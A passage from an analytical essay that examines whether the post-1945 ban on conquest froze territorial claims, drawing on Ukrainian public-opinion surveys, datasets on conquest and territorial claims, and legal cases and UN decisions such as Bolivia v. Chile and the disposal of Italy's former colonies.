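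Another study, *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, separates general guarantees of territorial integrity from treaties that forbid only violent gains. Over two centuries, general guarantees were associated with less territorial conflict, and bans on violent gains with more. States may sign such bans mainly where they already expect conflict, so the second finding may not support critics of the Kellogg-Briand Pact. The norm's strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted it, which supports the model's assumption that a ban works through the penalty for breaking it.

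All these studies have trouble accounting for the evenly matched claimant in the table. If that claimant realizes that a threat has become worthless and never makes one, there is no war or peace treaty to count. The studies are therefore better evidence of how the ban changed the way wars end than of how many peaceful transfers it prevented.

### Whether publics will give up land

The model assumes that each side would give up any piece of territory to avoid a large enough loss. In *At any cost*, Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon (2024) tested whether Ukrainians thought this way in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion. In a conjoint experiment, they asked 1,160 respondents to judge options whose features varied at random, including the number of civilian and military deaths and the risk of nuclear attack. Respondents rejected political and territorial concessions regardless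 of the death toll or nuclear risk. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that 79 percent opposed every option that would lead to a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv.

The same researchers repeated the experiment between December 2024 and January 2025 with 2,580 people, mostly in the same places, and added a version with higher costs. In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* they report that Ukrainians still categorically refused Russian control but had become less opposed to neutrality or the loss of territory. Ukrainians seemed more willing to bargain over land than before, but not over independence.

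The newest evidence comes from the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, which interviewed 1,026 adults by telephone between 21 November and 2 December 2026. Grushetskyi (2026), in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*, describes an experiment on the part of Donbas that Ukraine still holds, including the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Each respondent heard one of three proposals to give it up in return for American and European security guarantees:

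- With no details about the guarantees, 33 percent would accept the proposal and 61 percent called it absolutely unacceptable.
- If Ukraine had to withdraw first, and the American guarantees excluded troops, closing the skies and free weapons, 19 percent would accept and 75 percent would not.
- If Western troops deployed first, with a duty to repel a new Russian attack, 42 percent would accept and 51 percent would not.

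Ukraine would give up the same land in each version, so the differences show how much of the opposition comes from fear that Russia would break the deal. Only 320 to 355 people heard each version, with a margin of error of 7 points. The gap between 33 and 42 percent could be due to chance, but the gap between 19 and 42 percent is too large to be. The proposals varied both the order of events and the strength of the guarantees, so we cannot tell which mattered more.

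Other evidence also points to a commitment problem. In an analysis of Ukrainian polling published by Russia Matters, about a third of those who opposed concessions rejected them on principle. Most of the others expected Russia to attack again anyway and had little trust in Western guarantees. In the institute's latest survey, reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *80% of Ukrainians doubt current peace talks will end the war* (2026), 80 percent doubted that the current talks would bring lasting peace, up from 71 percent in March. Yet half of respondents refused to give up Donbas even with foreign troops in place. Some may have doubted that the troops would fight, while others probably valued the land, or the people living there, too much to give them up for any guarantee.

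Pressure on the holder has not reliably made it more willing to give up territory either. Mukhina (2026), in *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas*, reported in October that the share of Ukrainians ready to endure the war for as long as necessary had risen to 62 percent. It rose while Washington was easing sanctions on Russia and cutting intelligence support for Ukraine. By early December it had fallen to 55 percent, mainly because more people were unsure, but the share who found the loss of Donbas unacceptable stayed at 61 percent.

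During a war, people may hide that they are willing to concede. Good Authority's *Ukrainians don't think much of Putin's peace plan* describes a list experiment that checks for this. Respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and some lists include the sensitive statement. Comparing the counts from lists with and without it shows how much support it has without revealing anyone's answer. The researchers concluded that social pressure did not explain the opposition to ceding land Russia had occupied since 2022. But the Kyiv institute's survey left out people in occupied areas and those who had fled abroad since the invasion, and both groups have a large stake in any transfer.

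Seventy-two percent of Ukrainians think a referendum should decide on territorial concessions, according to УНН's *72% украинцев считают, что территориальные уступки должен решать народ на референдуме* (2026). A government bound by such a vote could not sign a deal that most voters found unacceptable, even if it thought the alternative was worse. But voters might not see every concession as a defeat. In a poll on 25 and 26 November, half of respondents said they would regard a peace deal signed at that time as a compromise, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Half of Ukrainians would view peace deal with Russia as a compromise* (2026).

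How leaders present a settlement can matter as much as its terms. Trager (2024), in *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, described the same negotiated settlement to a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Approval depended strongly on whether it was called a negotiating defeat for Israel or for the Palestinians, and on whether religious figures had endorsed it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Belief in territorial indivisibility and public preferences for dispute resolution*, found in a survey experiment in Japan that historical ownership made people more likely to see disputed land as indivisible. Those who believed this most strongly were much less willing to negotiate and more supportive of confrontation, including military action.

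Public attachment to a territory is therefore partly open to influence, and a leader who wants to keep the territory can strengthen that attachment. *Shaping Sustainable Peace* (Sudulich et al., 2026) tested possible settlements in Northern Ireland and Cyprus and found that territory divided the communities more than any other subject. Some provisions that benefited both communities did win support from both.

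Such attachment makes the ban more valuable to a holder than the table shows. If the public refuses any transfer to the evenly matched claimant, the claimant's threat leads to war. The claimant still expects 40, but the holder also expects only 40, instead of the 60 it would have kept under a deal. Here the ban leaves the claimant 20 worse off and the holder 40 better off.

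## Statistics: conquest, territorial claims and peaceful settlement since 1945

If the bargaining model is right, a ban on force should prevent some conquests and also some of the concessions that holders used to make to avoid war. Political scientists have counted conquests for decades. To find out whether concessions also became rarer, they needed a list of states' territorial claims, including the unsuccessful ones. No such list covered the whole world and the last two centuries until the 2010s.

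### What each dataset counts

Correlates of War's *Territorial Change (v6)* (2019) lists all the peaceful and violent changes of territory from 1816 to 2018 that involved at least one recognised state. It includes only cases in which land changed hands, so it omits Hungary's campaign for its old borders in the years when the campaign failed.

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, counts both successful and failed attempts at conquest. His latest list has 175 between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*. In his count, an attempt to seize an empty reef has the same weight as an attempt to seize a city.

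The Issue Correlates of War project, which Paul Hensel of the University of North Texas founded in the late 1990s, counts territorial claims. In *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001*, Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay say a claim counts only when someone with authority over foreign policy explicitly demands sovereignty over a specific piece of land that another state owns or administers. Bolivia's demand for a route to the sea therefore counts only when Bolivia names the land it wants. The researchers exclude calls for a region's independence and claims by groups without a recognised state of their own.

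Researchers counted 843 territorial claims between 1816 and 2001, treating each claim by one state against another as separate. The ICOW Project's *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set* groups a provisional list of 837 such claims into only 372 territories. The Spratly Islands in the South China Sea appear many times because several governments claim them.

These choices change the answer to whether territory has stopped changing hands by force. Measured by the number of people affected, it nearly had before Russia invaded Ukraine. In October 2022 The Economist calculated from the Correlates of War data that conquest gave perhaps 1 percent of the world's population new rulers in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. In the 40 years before the article, excluding Ukraine, conquest gave new rulers to fewer than 100,000 people, almost all of them in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan.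 Measured by the number of attempts, conquest is still fairly common, because small seizures continue. The number of open territorial claims rose from 59 at the end of 1945 to 107 at the end of 2001, although the number of states grew much faster.

### Conquest since 1945

Mark Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) made the best-known case that conquest had declined and that a norm was responsible. *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory* (Hensel, Allison and Khanani 2006) summarises his figures. Zacher listed 93 wars over territory between 1648 and 1945, and territory changed hands in about 80 percent of them. Of 40 such conflicts between 1946 and 2000, only about 30 percent had that result. He found no major case of successful expansion after 1976. He thought the norm had emerged between the world wars, won acceptance by the mid-1970s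 and grown stronger since, with Western democracies as its main promoters.

Zacher admitted that he had used different criteria for including wars before and after 1945, which is a serious problem for a comparison of percentages. If the later list includes smaller clashes, a larger share of wars will end with nobody gaining land, even if states behave as before. O'Mahoney reports that Zacher's share of wars in which someone gained land was 27 percent for 1951 to 2000, against 67 to 90 percent in earlier half-centuries, and that Altman's recalculation with consistent criteria raised the 27 percent to 59. That is still lower than in the earlier periods, but only slightly below the lowest of them.

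Hensel and colleagues objected on different grounds. They thought a norm against using force should be judged by attempts as well as successes, and 13 of Zacher's 40 post-war conflicts began after 1975, when the norm was supposedly at its strongest. This is a fair test of the norm, but successes matter more to the charge that the ban protects states that already hold territory, because a failed attack leaves the territory with its holder.

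Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, argued that conquest had changed in form more than in frequency. Attempts to take over whole states became rare, but states went on seizing parts of one another's territory. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small area and hoped to avoid a war, a tactic Altman calls the fait accompli. According to O'Mahoney, 28 percent of the attempts before 1980 were on unpopulated territory, compared with 60 percent afterwards, and the share of targets without a garrison rose from 31 to 60 percent.

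Altman concluded that states' growing reluctance to start wars explains the decline of large conquests better than any special respect for borders does. If states respected borders as such, small seizures should have declined too. He judged that the new data undermined most of the evidence for the norm's influence.

O'Mahoney thinks this is too narrow a view of what a norm does. A norm can also change how states justify what they have taken and whether others accept it. Zacher counted Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974 as evidence against the norm, but only Turkey has recognised the resulting state in the north of the island. O'Mahoney found 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which governments considered refusing to recognise the results of force, and in ten of them the refusal lasted. He also cites the lawyers Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, who argue that since the Second World War, states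 that repelled an attack have not then taken land beyond their old borders. The Soviet Union in 1945 is a large exception.

Both accounts predict the shift towards empty islands, so it does not settle this disagreement. A state that fears either war or isolation will choose a target nobody will fight for. In the bargaining model, in either case the penalty for taking a reef is much smaller than for taking a province.

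The ban is much more effective where people live. The Economist reports that, without small islands and unpopulated areas, the attempts at conquest in Altman's data fall from roughly one a year after the First World War to almost none. So the loophole is of little use to a state with a grievance about an inhabited province. The seizures that still happen also don't look much like a substitute for a missing procedure for revising borders. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material or ethnic value of the land explains few of them, and that states more often take territory "to be seen seizing it". They trace many attempts to military officers seeking to advance their careers, a motive that a hearing before an international body would do little to address.

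Kalpakian (2019), in *The decline of the territorial integrity norm (1947-2018)*, reviewed the border changes made without consent since 1945, including temporary ones, and reached a harsher verdict than Altman. He argued that governments had applied the rule so inconsistently, and so much for their own benefit, that it had lost its power as a rule. He drew on the *Paquete Habana* case of 1900, in which the US Supreme Court found a rule of customary law in the settled practice of states, which suggests that inconsistent practice might undo one.

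A list of violations is weak evidence about how often states respect territorial integrity, because it omits the borders that nobody attacked. It is better evidence about whether states are sincere when they invoke the principle. Kalpakian notes that countries have invoked it over Kosovo, Ukraine, Iraq and Syria, especially against intervention by rivals. That supports the critics who say that powers present their own interests as principles, but it does not show that borders have become easier to change.

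### Whether claimants still get settlements

*The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* (Hensel and Frederick 2017) is the study that bears most directly on the charge that bans on force serve the powers that already hold territory. It examines what happened to territorial claims as the norm grew stronger. It is a conference paper that Hensel still lists among his working papers, with no journal version. Its data stop in 2001, so they don't include Russia's annexations in Ukraine.

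They measure the norm mainly by counting the promises that states have made, in treaties with at least five members, to respect other members' territory. Some promises forbid only taking land by force, as Article 10 of the League Covenant did. Others are general, such as the one in the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation among Southeast Asian states. The Kellogg-Briand Pact does not count, because it never mentions territory.

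After the Locarno treaty of 1925, no multilateral treaty contained a general promise until African governments founded the Organization of African Unity in 1963. Hensel and colleagues explain that Africa's leaders feared that a challenge to one colonial border would lead to challenges to almost all of them. Weak new states therefore did more to spread the broadest form of the norm than did great powers satisfied with their territory. Hensel and colleagues read these general promises as ruling out even peaceful challenges to a border, but the wording does not require this, since a state can respect a border and still ask its neighbour to move it.

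Hensel and Frederick measured the general climate by the number of promises the average state had made by each year. They also counted how many promises the two states in a dispute shared, so they could compare, for example, a pair of neighbours with four treaties in common and a pair with one.

They used a regression model for counts to predict how many claims began or ended each year, with one observation for each of the 186 years from 1816 to 2001. They controlled for the number of states when predicting new claims and for the number of open claims when predicting endings. For individual claims they used a logit model, which estimates the chance that something happens to a given claim in a given year. They fitted it to more than 13,000 claim-years and controlled for the value of the territory, recent deadly fighting over it and the claimant's share of the two sides' combined power.

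| Outcome | More general promises worldwide | More promises against force worldwide | More promises of either kind shared by the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | Fewer | More | Not tested |
| Claims ending by any means | Fewer | No clear difference | Not tested |
| Deadly clashes over a claim | No clear difference | More | More, but borderline |
| Claims ending by military action | Fewer | No clear difference | Fewer |
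| Claims ending by peaceful agreement | Fewer | Fewer | No clear difference |

Hensel and Frederick conclude from the last row that the norm had little systematic effect on peaceful settlement. That reading is cautious, because when they measured the norm worldwide, peaceful endings became significantly less likely with either kind of promise. Only the promises that the two states shared made no difference.

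On their estimates, one more general promise per state goes with a fall of about 68 percent in the odds that a claim ends by military action in a given year, and about 29 percent in the odds that it ends by agreement. Over the whole period, agreements ended about five times as many claims as direct conquest did, so a smaller percentage fall in agreements can leave more claims open than a larger percentage fall in conquests.

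Peaceful endings to territorial claims did not become more common as conquest declined, as they should have if states had replaced conquest with negotiation. This is the best statistical support for the charge that the ban on force froze territory. The number of claims that ended each year also fell, from about 7.3 between 1900 and 1945 to 4.6 during the Cold War and 3.5 from 1990 to 2001, although the world had far more states by then. Hensel and Frederick point out that most territorial integrity treaties never aimed to settle claims, which is what critics of the ban complain about.

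Another possible explanation for the fall in agreements is that some of the older ones merely confirmed the result of fighting. Frederick and colleagues classify 9.2 percent of all endings as military conquest, but the figure rises to 25.1 percent when they add such settlements. These include 59 of the 355 endings they had first attributed to negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If Hensel and Frederick counted such settlements as peaceful, part of the decline they found is a decline in terms imposed by the winner, which few people would regret.

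Another weakness of the worldwide measure is that it gives all claims in the same year the same score, so the norm is hard to separate from anything else that changed over the same years, such as trade or nuclear weapons. One additional general promise per state is associated with 93 percent fewer new claims, which seems too large a drop for signing a treaty to cause. More likely, states stopped making claims for several reasons during the same decades in which general promises spread.

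The promises two states share are a better guide here, because they vary between disputes in the same year. For general promises, the estimated effect on peaceful endings is close to zero, with a plausible range from about 19 percent lower odds to 11 percent higher. So they probably did not make agreement much harder and certainly did not make it much easier. But states choose which treaties to sign. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, a 2009 study by Hensel, Allison and Khanani, found that such treaties typically came after a fall in territorial conflict rather than before it.

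Hensel and Frederick give too little attention to two control variables in their model of peaceful endings. A claimant with 90 percent of the two sides' combined power has roughly twice the odds of reaching an agreement in a given year as one with 10 percent. Agreements are also more likely when there has been deadly fighting over the claim in recent years. Carr would have expected both results, and so would Angus, who warned in 1937 that peaceful change would favor the strong. Hensel and Frederick do not test whether power mattered less once the norm was established. If it mattered just as much, the ban would have stopped strong claimants from attacking but would not have improved a weak claimant's chances in negotiations.

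An agreement may have given the claimant all, some or none of the disputed land. Another 16 percent of claims ended because the claimant gave up. The figures therefore don't show how often holders gave way. To count concessions, researchers would need to record who held each piece of land before and after the settlement, and how much of the claim the claimant obtained.

### Fewer claims, and different ones

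Frederick and colleagues counted 7.1 new territorial claims a year between 1900 and 1945, 5.7 during the Cold War and 3.8 from 1990 to 2001. The decline could mean that states became more content with their borders, or that they stopped claiming territory they no longer expected to get. The researchers also scored each territory on two six-point scales, one for practical value, such as natural resources and a strategic location, and one for attachment, such as ethnic ties or a memory of past rule. Among new claims, average practical value fell from 4.2 before 1945 to 3.0 after the Cold War, while attachment rose from 3.6 to 4.2.

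Governments seem to have dropped claims that were mainly about mines and harbours and kept those about what they regard as their homeland, which suggests they have become more selective rather than content with their borders. Frederick and colleagues suggest that changing norms may have discredited expansion for material gain while leaving some respect for the wishes of inhabitants. Hensel and Frederick found that claims to more valuable territory are less likely to end in agreement, which helps explain why so many disputes stay open.

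Of the 107 territorial claims still open at the end of 2001, 51 were in Asia and Oceania and nine were in Europe. Of the claims that began after 1989, 13 percent had led to deaths by 2001, compared with 33 percent of those from the era of the world wars. But the newer claims were at most twelve years old, so there had been less time for deaths to occur.

### Independence, secession and transfers between states

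Counting decolonization among the peaceful changes since 1945 would make the international order look very flexible. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, and most of the newcomers are former colonies. Britain, France and the other empires lost most of their territory while the ban on force was in effect, which counts against the view that the ban simply preserved the holdings of 1945. But most of the new states kept the borders that their colonial rulers had drawn, so decolonization changed who governed the land far more than it changed the borders.

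The Economist therefore sorted the territorial changes since 1816 into conquest, annexation, unification or secession, transfer of part of a territory to another country, and independence. Only transfers of part of a territory resemble what Hungary and Bolivia asked for. Some annexing countries used troops, as India did to absorb Goa in 1961.

In Africa, border changes in recent decades have come from secession, as in Eritrea and South Sudan, rather than conquest by a neighbour. The claims data leave out both movements because they cover only claims by recognised states, which is a serious gap when asking whom the ban on force serves. The same rule would have counted a German demand for Kenya in 1937 but not a demand by Kenyans themselves.

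### Unjust claims and the missing comparison

A fall in peaceful settlements is a loss only if the claims had merit. Bolivia's claim to its lost coast and Iraq's claim to Kuwait both count as claims, but few people would want a procedure that treated them alike. Nobody has coded the 843 claims for justice, and researchers probably could not do so without taking sides. The closest data they have are on history and identity. About 40 percent of claimants had ruled the territory at some time in the previous two centuries, and about 35 percent had ethnic, religious or similar ties to it. But a former ruler may have gained the territory by conquest, and inhabitants who have ties to a claimant may not want to be transferred to it.

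It is also unclear what would have happened without the ban. The UN Charter applied to almost the whole world within a few decades, so no similar group of states stayed outside it for comparison. Comparing the years before and after 1945 doesn't solve this problem, because so much else changed. The Economist lists several other reasons why conquest stopped being profitable. Modern economies depend on skilled people, who leave or refuse to work for an occupier, and cheaper shipping and lower tariffs let a country buy what it once had to seize.

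If those reasons are the main ones, the ban harmed claimants less than its critics suppose. Once conquest was no longer worthwhile, states holding territory would have had less reason to make concessions even without Article 2(4), and lifting the ban would not bring back the concessions they used to make.

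## Legal instruments since 1945: what treaty law, courts and the General Assembly can change

A claimant that wants a border moved lawfully can challenge the treaty that set it, sue the state that holds the territory, or appeal to the United Nations. Since 1945, governments have written far more law on all three than existed under the League of Nations. Most of the law that concerns borders has made the holding state's position more secure.

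### Treaties that establish a border

Some interwar lawyers hoped that *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine about changed circumstances, would let claimants escape old treaties. Governments kept the doctrine when they adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969, but Article 62 excludes any treaty that establishes a boundary.

The International Law Commission, which drafted the convention for the UN, explained in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that it wanted the doctrine as a "safety-valve". A treaty can become a heavy burden over time, and if the other party refuses any change and the law offers no relief, the burdened state may act outside the law. The Commission expected the doctrine to work mainly by making the other party readier to compromise.

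It set five conditions. The change must be fundamental, the parties must not have foreseen it, and it must affect circumstances that existed when they made the treaty. Those circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform.

A boundary treaty stays in force even if a claimant meets all five conditions. The Commission feared that without this exception the doctrine would cause "dangerous frictions" instead of peaceful change. It also chose the word "establishing" over "fixing" so that the exception would cover treaties that cede land as well as those that only draw a line. Hungary's treaty of 1920 and Bolivia's of 1904 both ceded land.

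The argument for a safety valve applies to borders at least as well as to tariffs or debts, since few grievances have led states to break the law more often. But the Commission was rightly concerned that a government that could declare its own border treaty dead would have a legal excuse to send in troops. A milder rule could have given the claimant a hearing without letting it cancel the treaty. The convention provides such a hearing for other treaties, by letting a state require conciliation if the other side objects to its claim of changed circumstances. This procedure, which ends in a non-binding report, is not available to a state claiming territory.

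The exception for boundary treaties probably harmed claimants less than it seems. The doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances releases a state from obligations it has yet to perform, but a cession is complete once the land has changed hands, as Chile argued in 1921. The International Court of Justice held in 1994, in a case between Libya and Chad, that a boundary fixed by treaty can remain in force after the treaty ends.

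Some members of the Commission worried that a total exclusion might conflict with self-determination. The majority replied that self-determination was an independent principle, on which a people could still rely. Afghanistan nevertheless declared, when it signed the convention, that the exception did not cover unequal treaties or treaties contrary to self-determination. The declaration was presumably aimed at the line that British India obtained from the Afghan ruler in 1893, which is now the border with Pakistan.

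A claimant might argue instead that the holder extorted the treaty. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the Charter. Wars fought before the Charter did not violate those principles. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that states should not recognise land taken by force as lawfully acquired, but it exempted valid agreements from before the Charter. Chile therefore has valid title to the coast it took from Bolivia, although a state that forced such a treaty on another today would gain no title from it.

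This rule supports the charge more directly than any other, because the holder's protection depends on having taken the land before the ban began. The usual defense is practical. Many borders in Europe and the Americas go back to a war, and cancelling every treaty dictated by a winner would leave few states sure of what they owned.

Under Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties (1978), a change of sovereign does not affect a boundary established by treaty, so new states inherit borders drawn in treaties they never signed. Kenya, for example, inherited the lines that Britain had agreed with Ethiopia and Italy. The convention entered into force only in 1996 and has just 23 parties, but states outside it are bound too, because the International Court of Justice regards the same obligation as part of general international law.

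Boundaries at sea may be harder to keep in place. Árnadóttir points out in *Termination of Maritime Boundaries Due to a Fundamental Change of Circumstances* that natural events can unexpectedly alter the coasts on which states based a boundary agreement.

### Uti possidetis and the frontier between Burkina Faso and Mali

Many borders were never set by treaty, because they began as boundaries within one empire. For these, international lawyers apply *uti possidetis*, the rule that new states keep the administrative borders they had at independence.

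The leading statement of the rule is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Frontier Dispute*, a case between Burkina Faso and Mali. Both countries had belonged to French West Africa and became independent in 1960. By 1983 they had agreed on most of their frontier (about two thirds by Burkina Faso's measurements, almost four fifths by Mali's), and they asked a five-judge chamber of the Court to determine the rest. They fought briefly over the frontier in December 1985, while the case was pending.

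Uti possidetis fixes borders as they stood at independence and does not restore earlier ones, so the judges had to establish where France's administrative line had run in 1959 and 1960. France had created the colony of Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, in 1919. In 1932 it abolished the colony and divided the districts among neighbouring colonies, and in 1947 it restored the colony within its old boundaries. France could therefore have erased the frontier permanently by administrative decision, but once the two countries were independent, the frontier became almost impossible to change. Both sides accepted that governing a village after 1960 had no legal effect, so the judges worked from colonial decrees, letters and maps.

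The judges justified the rule of keeping colonial borders as a way to prevent new states from fighting one another over their frontiers as soon as the colonial power leaves. They admitted that at first sight the rule conflicts outright with the right of peoples to self-determination, but answered that African states had chosen to keep the borders as the wisest way to protect the independence they had won. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Europeans imposed the rule on Africa after independence, but a weaker one to people left on the wrong side of a border, because it treats their government's choice as their own.

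The judges also called the rule "logically connected" with independence wherever it occurs. Boonen (2015), in *Borders in dispute*, shows that its historical use was much less uniform. In nineteenth-century South America, the term could refer to whatever land a new state actually controlled, including land it had conquered. Brazil used it that way, while its Spanish-speaking neighbours more often relied on the Spanish king's orders and disagreed about which year's orders counted. They also regarded their first borders as provisional and adjusted them regularly.

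The present rule is stricter and protects only the highest level of internal boundary. When Yugoslavia broke up in 1991, a European arbitration commission applied it to the republics, so Croatia kept its borders. Kosovo, a province of Serbia, did not qualify. Boonen's history shows that governments could have chosen a different rule, but not whether that would have led to fewer wars.

Under uti possidetis, two neighbouring states can still move their border by agreement. If they cannot agree, the old line remains the border, so the state it favours has no need to agree to a change.

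### The unused power to decide by fairness

Under Article 38 of its statute, the International Court of Justice may decide a case *ex aequo et bono*, on the basis of fairness rather than existing law, if both parties agree. This is the closest the court comes to Lauterpacht's legislature. A state that agreed to the procedure could lose territory that legally belonged to it. No two states have ever given the court this power.

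Burkina Faso and Mali expressly declined to let the judges decide their border dispute on the basis of fairness instead of law. The judges therefore refused to use fairness to correct the law or fill gaps in it, and used it only to interpret the law. Fairness made little difference to the border, though the judges divided one pool equally between the two countries. Georges Abi-Saab, the judge Mali had chosen, would have given fairness more weight because the people of the region were nomads who depended on access to water during droughts.

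States have good reason not to use this power. A holder confident of its title can only lose from its use, and a claimant with a strong legal case does not need it. In 1938 Bolivia and Paraguay let the presidents of six other American states fix their border in the Chaco on this basis, but they had already fought a war over the region and secretly agreed on the line.

### Bolivia's second attempt

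Bolivia's appeal to the League failed because it was a request to revise the 1904 treaty. In 2013 Bolivia took Chile to the International Court of Justice and asked the judges to declare that Chile had a duty to negotiate Bolivia's sovereign access to the sea. Bolivia did not ask them to reopen the border because the court's jurisdiction came from the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty that lets American states sue one another but excludes matters that earlier treaties already governed.

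Chile objected that this was the old claim in another form. The court let the case go ahead in 2015, but it observed that the alleged duty would not oblige Chile to reach an agreement, so even a complete victory for Bolivia would have left the border where it was.

The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018) describes the more than a century of talks that Bolivia relied on. In 1895 Chile agreed to transfer Tacna and Arica to Bolivia if it acquired them permanently, but the treaty never took effect. In 1950 Chile agreed to open negotiations, which soon stalled. The two countries came closest to agreement after 1975, when Chile considered ceding land in return for an equal area of Bolivian territory. Peru also had to consent under the 1929 protocol. It proposed an area that all three states would govern together, but neither Chile nor Bolivia accepted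 this, and in 1978 Bolivia suspended relations with Chile.

In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), the International Court of Justice decided by twelve votes to three that Chile had no duty to negotiate with Bolivia. Chile had repeatedly expressed its willingness to talk but had never bound itself to do so. Bolivia had not shown that it had relied on these statements to its detriment, which might have prevented Chile from going back on them. The UN Charter did not create a duty to negotiate either, because it requires states to settle disputes peacefully but lets them choose the means. The Organization of American States' eleven resolutions on the subject were only recommendations. The judges also rejected Bolivia's argument that all these things together might create a duty that none of them created alone.

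The decision is sensible in one respect, because cautious governments would stop offering to talk if such offers gradually turned into a duty. But it also means that a state that holds territory may lawfully refuse even to discuss a border, unless it has promised otherwise. The judges added that their finding did not prevent the two countries from continuing to talk, and that meaningful negotiations were possible "with willingness on the part of the Parties", but Bolivia had gone to court to make Chile negotiate even if it was unwilling.

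### The General Assembly and Italy's colonies

The General Assembly can consider whether a border is fair, which courts normally cannot do, but Article 14 of the Charter allows it only to make recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, though any of its five permanent members can veto them. In 1993, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Council guaranteed the border between the two countries and insisted that the commission marking it on the ground had not reallocated any territory.

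Once, however, as part of the peace with Italy, four governments promised in advance to do whatever the Assembly recommended. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty of Peace with Italy* (1948), signed in February 1947, Italy ceded the Dodecanese islands to Greece and other land to France and Yugoslavia. The victors were still moving a defeated aggressor's borders less than two years after the Charter took effect. Italy also renounced Libya, Eritrea and Italian Somaliland, which Allied forces had occupied during the war.

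The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should have these colonies. The Soviet Union had asked to administer part of Libya, which alarmed the British. In an annex to the treaty, which Papers Past reproduces, the four gave themselves a year from the treaty's entry into force to reach agreement. For any territory still in dispute after that, the Assembly would make a recommendation, which the four would accept and take measures to carry out.

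None of the four could be sure what the Assembly would recommend. Each presumably preferred an uncertain result to letting a rival have its way or leaving the question open. The year ended in September 1948 without an agreement.

At first the Assembly could not agree either. In May 1949 Britain and Italy backed a plan to divide Libya among British, French and Italian administrations for ten years. It collapsed when the proposal to give Italy its share fell one vote short of the necessary two thirds. The Assembly also heard spokesmen for organisations from the territories, and on 21 November it voted on each colony separately. *Question of the disposal of the former Italian colonies* (UN General Assembly, 1949) gives the result for Libya, and companion records give the results for the other two colonies.

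| Territory | For | Against | Abstained | Recommendation in 1949 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 49 | 0 | 9 | Independence by 1 January 1952 | Independent in December 1951 |
| Italian Somaliland | 48 | 7 | 3 | Italian administration for ten years, then independence | Independent in July 1960 |
| Eritrea | 47 | 5 | 6 | A commission to study the inhabitants' wishes | Federation with Ethiopia in 1952 |

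Britain and France kept the promise in Libya, running the country until its independence and giving up control on time. They lost fairly little by complying, since the new king was friendly to Britain and soon let it keep military bases.

The UN General Assembly returned Italian Somaliland to Italy as a trust territory with a fixed date for independence, which Italy met. On the day it became independent, the territory united with British Somaliland to form Somalia. The new state claimed the land where many Somalis still lived under Ethiopian, Kenyan and French rule. In 1977 it invaded Ethiopia to take the Ogaden and lost.

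Eritrea had the worst outcome. The UN General Assembly sent a commission and in December 1950 recommended that Eritrea become a self-governing unit in a federation with Ethiopia. Britain carried this out and left in 1952. Ten years later the Ethiopian emperor dissolved the federation and annexed Eritrea. The UN's commissioner had advised that the Assembly could take the matter up again if anyone violated the arrangement, but the Assembly did nothing. Eritreans fought until 1991 and became independent in 1993. The four powers had kept their promise, but that promise did not oblige anyone to protect the settlement after the handover.

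The Assembly was cautious about borders even here. Its resolution also asked a committee how to delimit the colonies' boundaries, but only where they were "not already fixed by international agreement" (UN General Assembly, 1949).

So the exception still rested on consent, though the four powers gave theirs before they knew the outcome. None of them was giving up land that it regarded as its own, because the land belonged to Italy, which had just lost a war. Chile would be risking its own territory if it made a similar promise about its northern coast. No state has yet made the Assembly such a promise about land it regards as its own.

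### The partition plan for Palestine

On 29 November 1947 the Assembly voted by 33 to 13, with ten abstentions, to recommend dividing Palestine into an Arab state and a Jewish state, with Jerusalem under international rule. Britain, which held Palestine under a League mandate, had asked for the Assembly's advice but had not promised to follow it. It abstained from the vote and then refused to help impose a plan that one side rejected.

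The Jewish Agency, which represented the Jewish community, accepted the plan, but the Arab leadership and the neighbouring Arab states rejected it. Arabs made up about two thirds of the population, but the plan assigned more than half of the land to the Jewish state. Fighting began almost at once. The Assembly had asked the Security Council to help carry out partition, but in February 1948 the United States argued that the Council could act to keep the peace, not to enforce the Assembly's plan. Britain left in May, Israel declared its independence, and Arab armies invaded. The armistice lines of 1949 left Israel with more than three quarters of the territory. The planned Arab state was not created, and the Assembly's partition line never became a border.

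A promise like the one about Italy's colonies would have obliged Britain to carry out the plan for Palestine, but it might not have been enough, because British troops would have had to impose the plan on a majority that opposed it. In Libya, most people wanted what the Assembly recommended. The recommendation on Palestine still had some effect. Israel's founders cited it in 1948 as a source of legitimacy, and so did the Palestine Liberation Organization when it declared a Palestinian state in 1988. Boonen thinks the violence after the partitions of India and Palestine also helped persuade diplomats to keep existing lines in later cases.

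### Decolonization

Decolonization affected far more land and people than any other revision of the period. The Charter did not require it. In 1945 the colonial powers accepted a duty to develop self-government in their colonies, with no mention of independence or a date.

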